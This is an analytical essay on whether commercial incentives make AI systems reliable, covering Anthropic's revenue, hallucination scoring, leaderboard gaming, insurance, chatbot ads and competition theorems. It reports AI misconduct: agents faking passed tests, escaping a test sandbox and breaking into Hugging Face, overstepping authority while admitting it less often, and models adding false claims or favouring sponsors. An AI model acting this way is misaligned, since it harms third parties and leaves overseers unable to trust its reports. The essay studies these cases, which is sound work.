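Anthropic is the natural test of whether buyers who can judge reliability will pay for it, because it has presented itself as the careful AI company since its founding and sells mostly to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that they made up 80% of its business, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion*.

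Companies often report a run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to figures collected by Willison (2026). The prospectus gives actual revenue, and a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

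Large customers account for much of the spending. More than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year before, and some 250 had spent at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These buyers are best able to judge reliability, because spending $50,000 to test an assistant first makes sense for a company that spends $1 million a year on it, but not for someone who pays $20 a month.

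The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. A business that had found the assistant unreliable would be unlikely to have increased its spending that much.

Programming was an important part of this. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Code, its coding agent, had reached a revenue run rate of more than $2.5 billion, double its level at the start of the year. Faults show up sooner in code than in other AI products, so this spending fits the theory that buyers will reward quality where they can judge it.

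None of this proves that customers were paying for reliability itself. Anthropic credits its growth to business customers who will pay more than ordinary consumers, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to courting those customers early, and said it might not last. On this account, Anthropic picked the right market before its competitors did, and a less careful company could have done the same.

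Capability is a more serious rival explanation, because a model that can solve harder problems will also fail less often on easy ones. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models seemed less useful in practice than competitors'. He writes that people had disliked several versions of Claude Opus and been impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, customers judge quality quickly and shift their spending accordingly. That supports the judgment premise, but it doesn't show that a cautious model would keep its customers against a more capable and less cautious one.

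Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts. The effect on growth was modest, but it suggests that Anthropic's good reputation doesn't let it charge whatever it likes.

Some of the demand may have come from competitors buying a model's answers to train their own systems, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises the question of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillation, but the amended filing gave no figure.

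To isolate the effect of reliability on buyers' choices, researchers would need to compare how often businesses renew two equally capable, similarly priced assistants, one of which cheats more often on tests. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Fewer invented answers, and tests that reward guessing

Language models sometimes make false statements, such as citing a book that nobody wrote. Buyers complain about these errors more than about almost any other fault, and the errors have become less common. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, the standard model gave 44% fewer answers containing a major factual error than GPT-4o, and the reasoning version gave 78% fewer than its predecessor, o3.

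The rate of invented answers did not fall steadily. On OpenAI's own test of facts about people, o3, released in April 2025, invented answers to 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for the older o1. Customers used o3 anyway. Market pressure may have brought the rate down again afterward, but newer models are also better at most things and more of them look up facts on the web, so market pressure can't explain all of the improvement.

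Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the industry's tests hold back progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is only 10% sure therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Nearly all of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

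Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model that is right with probability p gains from answering only when

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is 3 points, it should answer when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published an example from a test of short factual questions that shows what ordinary scoring conceals.

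| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Ranked by correct answers, o4-mini wins by two points, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A buyer who trusted the ranking would pick the less reliable model, and a seller who wanted to top the ranking would have to train its model to guess. The premise that buyers can judge reliability fails here because buyers who can't test a model themselves rely on scores, and these scores count correct answers without penalizing wrong ones.

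Kalai and colleagues do not claim that better scoring would eliminate errors. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear only once in the training data and follow no pattern. But a model could decline to answer questions about them, and buyers could reward it for doing so if they could tell from test results which models decline and which guess.

### Rankings that sellers can game

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by having the public vote for the better of two anonymous replies. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its new Llama 4 model had come second. That version had been tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released. The released version came 32nd when the site added it.

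*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best score from many versions inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If chance typically shifts each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest of 27 scores will, on average, be about 20 points above the models' true level. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that early testing helps companies find out what users like.

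User preferences are a further difficulty. In data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's voters were the group that most favored agreement when the user was wrong. A company that honestly improves its Chatbot Arena ranking may therefore still be making its model more flattering.

Business customers can partly avoid the problem by testing models on their own work. A person choosing a chatbot for companionship or health advice has no comparable test and must rely on rankings, advertisements and friends.

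### Robotaxis: one company grew and another closed

Driverless taxis look like the clearest case of a market that rewards safety. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had no comparable scandal, and by its own count its paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to more than 250,000 in April 2025.

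Passengers had little to do with Cruise's fall. Three weeks after the accident, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere two days later. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. California's permits exist only for self-driving cars, so the case supports the government thesis more than the market thesis.

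General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Waymo's success was part of that competition, and in this sense competition did hurt the company that had fallen behind. But Waymo also had a very rich owner, and a regulator's order removed its main American rival.

A passenger could not have judged the two companies' safety from her own rides. She could tell whether the car braked smoothly, but fatal accidents are too rare for her to learn anything about them that way. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016, RAND Corporation) calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 3 divided by the death rate, to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Safe driving is therefore a credence good for each passenger, and only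 an institution that sees the whole fleet's record can assess it.

An insurer can judge how reliable an AI system is. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The study isn't fully independent because Waymo took part, but Swiss Re used its own data on human drivers, and insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk.

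### Insurers who price the risk and insurers who avoid it

Insurance could supply the judgment that buyers lack. If insurers charge more to cover unreliable chatbots, customers can easily compare reliability by comparing premiums. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the policy began. Before insurers can write such a policy, someone with money at stake has to test the system.

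In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions for now. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

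One reason is that thousands of businesses use the same model. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million and rarely more than $130 million. If one fault in a shared model causes all the losses, the average payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion at once. Premiums based on the average would fall far short of that.

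If a business's insurance excludes harm its chatbot does to customers, the business bears the whole loss, so it has good reason to choose the chatbot carefully. But it also loses the insurer's judgment of the chatbot's reliability, and a small firm may not realize that it is uninsured.

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travelers after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused him the money and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

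The sum was trivial, and few passengers would take an airline to a tribunal over a fare, so the law's deterrence condition is far from met. The ruling matters because it puts the loss on the party best placed to prevent it. Moffatt could not judge the chatbot, but Air Canada could have checked its answers against the airline's own rules. An airline that expects to pay for wrong answers has a reason to buy a system that gives fewer of them. This kind of liability, which made the difference in the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues, comes from the general law of negligence, so it counts in favor of the market thesis.

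### Buyers who knew and bought anyway

Being able to judge reliability doesn't help if buyers see the danger and don't mind it. In July 2025 xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks on X. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating Grok over its sexualized images of women, the department said it would bring Grok into its own networks. Grok's consumer audience more than doubled over a year that included that scandal.

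The department may have thought, not unreasonably, that a chatbot's conduct on a social network was weak evidence of how a separately configured version would behave in an office. It also wanted several suppliers. Consumers may have come for Grok's other features or, in some cases, for the images. All of these explanations are consistent with the premise that buyers can judge reliability, because these buyers weren't deceived. They are harder to reconcile with LeCun's prediction that people won't want dangerous machines, which depends on buyers acting on what they know.

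### Safety work that pays for itself

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance a company gives up to make a system safe. An "alignment windfall" is safety work that also raises the company's profits, ideally within a year or so. If most safety work brought windfalls, commercial incentives could align AI behavior with user interests with little help from courts or regulators.

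*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that alignment research is a source of competitive advantage. It lists ten techniques that people often regard as safety measures but that also improve a model's performance, such as training models to criticize and correct answers. Where safety costs extra at first, the essay predicts that the cost will fall, as the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. But governments subsidized solar panels for decades before the panels could compete, so the example shows that an extra cost can become a commercial advantage, not that ordinary competition will bring this about.

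Preference training, the RLHF described earlier, turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions and refused some dangerous requests, and customers paid for the result. It also trained the models to flatter users. Developers profited from both effects, so they couldn't tell from profit alone which one was alignment.

Several of the cases above fit the idea well:

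- A coding agent that solves the problem instead of faking a passed test saves its customers money, and they can see that it does.
- A model that admits ignorance is worth more to a business that has to answer for its mistakes, as Air Canada did.
- A robotaxi with fewer crashes costs less in claims and is less likely to lose its permit.

In each of them somebody other than a satisfied user detects the failure, whether a program that crashes, a tribunal or an insurer.

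Character.AI's decision to close open-ended chat to teenagers does not fit the forecasts, because the company gave up an audience. Training a chatbot to be frank with users who are in the wrong does not fit either, because users in the experiments rated the frank version lower. Sycophancy tests fit only after an embarrassment like the one in April 2025 has made failing them bad for business.

Anthropic's prospectus is a fair indication of how profitable a company that believes in safety expects safety to be. In it, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, as NDTV Profit reports, and that people could sue over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic thereby acknowledges a commercial incentive for safety, although companies list almost every conceivable danger in such documents.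 Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic also plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing. It would have had good reason to advertise that willingness if investors believed that bearing such costs was usually profitable.

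## Competition, advertising and who pays

Competition between AI companies might help users even if no company cares about their interests, because each company may point out what its rivals leave out. In the same way, a homeowner who knows nothing about roofs can learn a lot by asking two rival roofers. This competition matters most when someone other than the user pays the company, as advertisers do for a free chatbot.

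### Two biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* turns this idea into a theorem, the strongest formal case for the market thesis. In its setup, a user has to make a decision that depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI companies offer models with more information than she has, and each company has its own reasons to care what she decides. The companies release their models first, which fixes how the models will talk to her. She then sees how each model behaves, consults one or more, and decides.

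One of the paper's illustrations is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug makers. In a version with invented numbers, drug A is right for half the patients and drug B for the other half. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one is worth 0. Companies A and B care about the patient as much as she does, but each also gains 14 whenever she prescribes its own drug.

| Right drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
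|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 24 | 10 | 17 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| B | A | 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 24 | 17 |

If Company A had the only model, it would do best by recommending drug A for everyone. It would gain 19 per patient on average, compared with 17 for honest advice, and the doctor would be right half the time.

Suppose Company B releases a model that always recommends drug B. The doctor tries both models, finds them equally useless and settles for Company A's, so Company B gets only 5 per patient. If Company B released an honest model instead, she would switch to it and the company would get 17 per patient. Company A could win her back only with an equally honest model, so she gets good advice even though both companies would have preferred to mislead her.

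This works because the companies' biases cancel out. In every row of the table, the average of the two companies' payoffs is exactly 7 more than the doctor's. The theorem's market-alignment condition generalizes this. It requires weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that in every possible outcome

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's payoff, the companies' payoffs are U₁, U₂ and so on, and ε is the largest error. In the example both weights are ½, c is −7 and ε is zero.

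When the condition holds, the user is at most 2ε worse off in any Nash equilibrium than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. In a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its model alone, so no company would gain by switching to the model that is best for the user. The weighted average of the companies' gains from such a switch therefore cannot be positive. That average differs from the user's own gain by at most 2ε, up to ε before the switch and up to ε after it, so she could gain at most 2ε.

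The argument also requires the user to react the same way whichever company makes the switch. She will if she tests all the models and then uses only the best one.

### When every seller leans the same way

The condition fails if the companies share a bias. Suppose a fifth of the doctor's patients need no drug, and both companies now gain 7 from any prescription, whoever makes the drug. Leaving such a patient alone is worth 10 to the doctor, and prescribing a needless drug is worth only 4. A company gets 11 from the needless drug (4 plus 7) and 10 from honest advice, so neither has a reason to advise honestly. No choice of weights helps, because both companies have the same bias. The smallest possible ε is 3.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor will fall no more than 7 short of the best result, when a right decision is worth 10.

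Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots from different AI companies already lean toward the user's opinion. Chatbots funded by advertising would also share a bias toward recommending purchases, since few advertisers will pay for advice not to buy.

The experiments in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* give mixed evidence on how often biases cancel. The researchers treated one language model's judgments of 1,000 moral scenarios as the user's, then had the same model judge the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted mix of the 100 versions had about half the squared error of the best single version on the moral scenarios, and about a quarter on film ratings by real people. But a plain average of the versions predicted the film ratings less accurately than the best single version. Averaging would have removed most of the error if the versions' errors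 had been independent, so the versions probably erred in the same direction. Rewordings of one model's instructions are also a weak stand-in for companies with different owners and customers.

The theorem also takes the judgment premise for granted. It assumes the user knows how each model behaves, draws the right conclusions from its answers and picks the one that serves her best. But a person who prefers the flattering chatbot will pick that one, and competitors will make theirs flatter too. The theorem does not cover the seller's reputation either, and competition can weaken the incentive to protect it by reducing the profit a good name brings. So competition can make up for sellers whose interests conflict with those of buyers, but only if buyers already judge well.

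### One model for everyone, or one for each user

The theorem assumes a single user, but real users disagree with one another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users and finds that the result depends on whether companies can treat different users differently.

Suppose Ann and Ben own shops and both need to know which product will sell next season. Company 1 gains 1 if Ann stocks the right product and 3 if Ben, a competitor of its partners, stocks nothing new. Company 2 has the reverse interests. If each company must offer one model to everybody, it tells Ben whatever it tells Ann. Company 1 would give up 3 to gain 1 by informing them, so it releases a model that reveals nothing. Company 2 does the same, so neither shopkeeper learns which product will sell, although both companies know.

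If the companies can personalize, Company 1 can inform Ann but not Ben, and Company 2 can inform Ben. Collina and colleagues prove that with personalization, and under a similar condition on the companies' interests, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has the information all the companies share. They also compared the opinions of demographic groups in American surveys with those of language models, and found that a weighted mix of models matched the groups fairly well. The match improved as they added models, though some groups were harder to match.

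The result favors chatbots with accounts and memory over models that anyone can download and run, which behave the same way for everybody. But it again depends on each user recognizing good advice, because a model that adapts to someone who mistakes flattery for good advice will get better at flattering them.

### Training models to win customers

For *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, commented on the messages and picked one, with no way to check what the messages said. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of them had chosen. In a second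 version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results of the second version. "Votes won" is the trained model's share of the audience's choices when it competed with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o flagged a message for misrepresenting the product or containing disinformation.

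| Task | Model | Votes won | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six rows, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign rhetoric and posts that encouraged unsafe behavior also became more common.

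The increases sound larger in the summary than they are. The summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and the sales figure is a lead in simulated contests. Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13. When the researchers replaced the audience's life stories with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not rise on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

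Real people also preferred the sales pitches from the trained version of Llama, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Like the simulated audience, they only read a description, so they couldn't discover that a watch case wasn't silicone and return it. The experiment also had no reviews, repeat customers or courts, so it left out most of what the market thesis relies on to keep sellers honest. It is good evidence of the effects of competition for attention where people never find out the truth, as often happens with news posts, but weaker evidence about shops that accept returns.

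Model makers can limit such training. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's checks rejected the election material. The researchers found no similar barrier to training models for sales or social media.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to *OpenAI Ads* (Ungelenk, 2026). Within six weeks, the test was bringing in revenue at a rate of roughly $100 million a year. OpenAI extended the ads to 31 European markets in August, and the advertising company Aleph now sells ChatGPT ad space in 44 countries, according to *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări* (Monitorul de Galati). The ads run on the free and low-cost plans, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them there.

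Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, labeled "sponsored". According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a separate language model infers from the conversation what the user is looking for, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. The choice of ad also draws on the user's wider use of ChatGPT unless they switch personalization off, as Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* explains.

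OpenAI defends advertising by arguing that most people will never pay for ChatGPT. This is a fair argument, since a student who cannot afford a subscription is probably better off with a free chatbot and ads than with none. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, the company has set itself five principles: ads must serve its mission, leave answers independent, keep conversations private from advertisers and give users control, and OpenAI must put users' trust ahead of revenue. Benji Shomair, who runs the ad business, said the company has refused some requests from partners.

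OpenAI also says its rules keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to Inc. Russia. This may matter to users because a seller funded by ads gains from long conversations, but gains nothing by prolonging a lonely person's conversation if it shows no ads there. The rule works only if the software recognizes such conversations, which is difficult when, for example, a question about dieting comes from someone with an eating disorder. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests that the matching of ads to conversations was still crude in August.

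Most of the published evidence is about results for advertisers. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its paid search ads overall, and 93% of the people who reached the leather goods maker Portland Leather through ChatGPT ads had never visited its site before. Two verification companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, are testing whether ads appear in places that suit the advertisers' brands, which protects advertisers. Protecting users would require someone to ask ChatGPT the same product questions before and after a brand starts advertising and compare the answers.

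Ads don't seem to have driven many users away from ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and now has 1.2 billion, according to Inc. Russia. Users may have stayed because the ads are harmless or because they barely notice them.

### Whether sponsorship changes the answer

Influencing a chatbot's answer would be worth far more to a seller than placing an ad below it. OpenAI's advertising revenue target of $2.5 billion, reported by Digiday, comes to about $2 per weekly user. If a chatbot earned a 5% commission on flights, persuading one traveler to take an $800 flight instead of a $400 one would bring in an extra $20, ten times as much.

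In 2026 Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models instructions that gently favored a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examines the experiment. The test shows that most models would probably follow such an instruction if a company gave it. It does not show that ChatGPT favors its advertisers, because OpenAI says it gives its model no such instruction.

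The follow-up study found that a short request from the user for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table presumably puts the two prices side by side, making it clear that the sponsor's flight costs more. But the traveler has to think of asking, and people who already suspect the chatbot need this protection least.

Concern for quality gives AI companies little reason to keep ads out of their models' answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to include ads in their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Users may also find an ad inside an answer harder to spot than one below it, and those who don't notice the ad have no reason to leave over it.

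Where advertisers pay, the argument that commercial incentives align AI with users' interests depends on OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answers. Digiday notes that Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, years before an app harvested data on up to 87 million people for the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. OpenAI's promise is under a year old, and its advertising business is still small.

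### Claude without ads

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. It promoted the pledge with Super Bowl commercials, including one in which a man asks a therapist how to talk to his mother and the therapist recommends a dating site. AdExchanger reported that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose 11% after the game. A Super Bowl commercial would bring in new users whatever it promised, so the increase doesn't show how many of them cared about ads.

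Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so keeping the pledge costs it little. The pledge also means that free users of Claude bring in no revenue, so Anthropic has less reason than OpenAI to offer generous free use to people who can't pay.

Under the competition theorem, Anthropic's pledge matters even to people who use other chatbots. The theorem's condition fails when every company shares a bias, but it can hold if just one company lacks that bias. If ChatGPT's answers began to favor sponsors, users could compare them with Claude's, and OpenAI would risk losing those who noticed. Claude has other biases, but sponsorship would not bias its answers. The pledge is voluntary, however, and Anthropic could drop it if advertising became profitable enough.

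### When someone else chooses the system

Many people use an AI system that their employer, school or bank chose. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* mentions that a user's employer might try several models and sign a contract with one. The guarantee in the paper's theorem applies to whoever chooses the model, so the worker benefits only as far as she and her employer want the same thing.

Employers' and workers' interests mostly align in coding, where employers' demand for reliable code also serves programmers. They differ when a worker asks the company's assistant whether she can claim overtime for last month. Her employer will have tested the assistant before buying it, but has little reason to reject one that answers that question vaguely. She cannot take her business elsewhere, because the employer is the customer.

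An employer or a bank has some right to limit what its AI system does. Nobody expects a bank's chatbot, or a clerk at its counter, to recommend another bank's mortgage. But owning the chatbot doesn't justify the bank in letting it falsely tell a customer that the bank's mortgage is the cheapest on the market. The flight experiment covers a borderline case, because the traveler thinks she is getting advice and the operator has given the model a reason to favor one answer.

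Competition can still help if users are free to leave the company that chose the model. A travel agency whose chatbot keeps selling overpriced flights will lose travelers who check prices elsewhere. An employee using a model chosen by their employer would have to change jobs to leave.

### Agents that shop

When AI agents buy things for people, more parties might pay the AI company. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy products within ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT recommended. A year later it began testing a format called Sponsored Agents, according to Ungelenk. If such an agent speaks openly for a brand, users can discount what it tells them, as they would with a salesman.

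Ads aimed at the user's agent are harder to guard against. An agent gathers information from other software, such as a service that lists hotels. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines services that return ads along with the information. The agent reads the ad, but the user may never see it or its "sponsored" label.

Sellers can also write their product descriptions for the agents. *Moloch's Bargain* points out that using simulated customers is no longer a weakness of its experiment when agents do the buying, because the real customers are then language models too. A seller could train its pitches on copies of the buying model, millions of times and at little cost, and the shopper would see only what the model chose.

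But an agent can also read a hundred offers and compare prices and return policies, which shoppers seldom have time to do, and it can ask for the table that few people think to request. The doctor in the example got honest advice because she tried both models before choosing one. An agent could give an ordinary shopper the same advantage, provided that only the shopper pays it.

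## Faults that customers do not see and harm to other people

A shopper who pays for her own agent will stop using it if it wastes her money. She has less reason to stop if it breaks into a hotel's booking system to get her a cheap room, and she may never find out. The carry-over premise is that sellers who meet their customers' demands will also remove faults that customers don't see or that hurt only other people.

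### Why selling agents might make them obedient

The premise looks strongest for agents, which may work unsupervised for hours in a customer's email, accounts and code. A business won't keep an agent that deletes a customer list to save space, so developers have to train agents to respect limits. A model that respects its customer's limits may also respect those set by other people.

Cheating is a good example, since a coding agent that fakes a passed test costs its customer money. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by searching for the answers to the test. If both faults come from the same habit, training agents out of it to please customers would also have protected Hugging Face.

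Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based the argument on competition, writing that companies must solve alignment to win the race to general AI. One reader who defended him in an online debate thought the pressure in his argument came less from customers than from society, which would refuse to let companies release dangerous systems. For that to work, prominent experts have to demand rigorous safety, politicians have to listen, and the law has to give politicians some power over the companies. On this reading, Aschenbrenner's argument supports the government thesis more than the market thesis. The reader also thought that rules on releasing AI would be hard to write well, and that rules on developing it would be much harder to write but eventually necessary.

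### Systems that appear to do the job

Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much customers' demands would influence AI companies. In an online exchange, Critch said he expected trillion-dollar technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what they want, so he advised new researchers to work on something the companies would neglect.

Christiano agreed that the companies would try to solve the problem. But he replied that few people were working on it yet, and that a research field cannot grow overnight when the money arrives. AI might also improve too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute. He added that for many purposes people would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system, as long as it seemed to do a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits that people could understand. He concluded that commercial incentives might not be enough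 to make AI safe.

A critic of Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that companies will make sure a system appears to do what users want, which is different from making one that still does so as it grows more powerful. The critic expected companies to spend heavily to avoid another embarrassment like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in 2023, but thought, like ceselder, that they would have much less reason to study models that deceive their developers. The critic mainly feared that the profitable work would make systems look safe, and that people would then stop looking for the remaining faults.

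An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a customer learns that an agent has exceeded its authority only when the agent admits it. If o is the share of tasks on which the agent oversteps and h is the share of those oversteps it admits, then

oversteps the customer hears about = o × h

An old agent oversteps on 4% of tasks and admits three-quarters of the cases, so the customer learns of overstepping on 3% of tasks. A new agent oversteps on 8% and admits a quarter, so the customer learns of it on 2%. The new agent oversteps twice as often but looks better to the customer. Training on customers' complaints would not reliably help, because an agent can reduce complaints either by overstepping less or by admitting less.

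### Harm that falls on strangers

Critch worried instead that a system could do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. He wanted new researchers to study interactions among multiple AI systems and interested parties, because those interactions determine what companies want their systems to do.

Customers may even prefer the more harmful system. In another invented example, a customer chooses between a cautious agent, which stops at obstacles, and a pushy one, which looks for a way around them. Each finished task is worth $50 to the customer, and each overstep does $300 of damage. The pushy agent oversteps four times, harming the customer once and strangers three times.

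| Per 100 tasks | Cautious agent | Pushy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 80 | 90 |
| Value of finished tasks | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| Damage to the customer | $0 | $300 |
| Damage to strangers | $0 | $900 |
| Net gain to the customer | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| Net gain to everyone | $4,000 | $3,300 |

The customer gains $200 by buying the pushy agent, but the world as a whole loses $700. A court could correct this only if the strangers found out whose agent had harmed them.

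### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Agents running on the two models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents of their own.

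OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that one experimental model accessed an Australian health system's database.

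The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the agents had no customers who could complain or cancel. Rules that covered only the release of AI products would not have applied either. Customers could put pressure on OpenAI only through its reputation. Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio, which supplies technology to businesses, told Alspach that the incident was "extremely scary", but none of these accounts mentions a business that left OpenAI because of it.

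OpenAI halted development of its models after disclosing the attack. A company that has lost control of its agents has good reason to stop even without publicity, but the attack was also in the news, so the timing does not show whether staff judgment or publicity led to the halt.

The best evidence for carry-over came the following September. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. It called Astra its "most aligned model" and told customers that they could delegate work to it with more confidence. Less than two months after the fault had hurt a third party, OpenAI was using the improvement as a selling point, evidently because it thought buyers would care.

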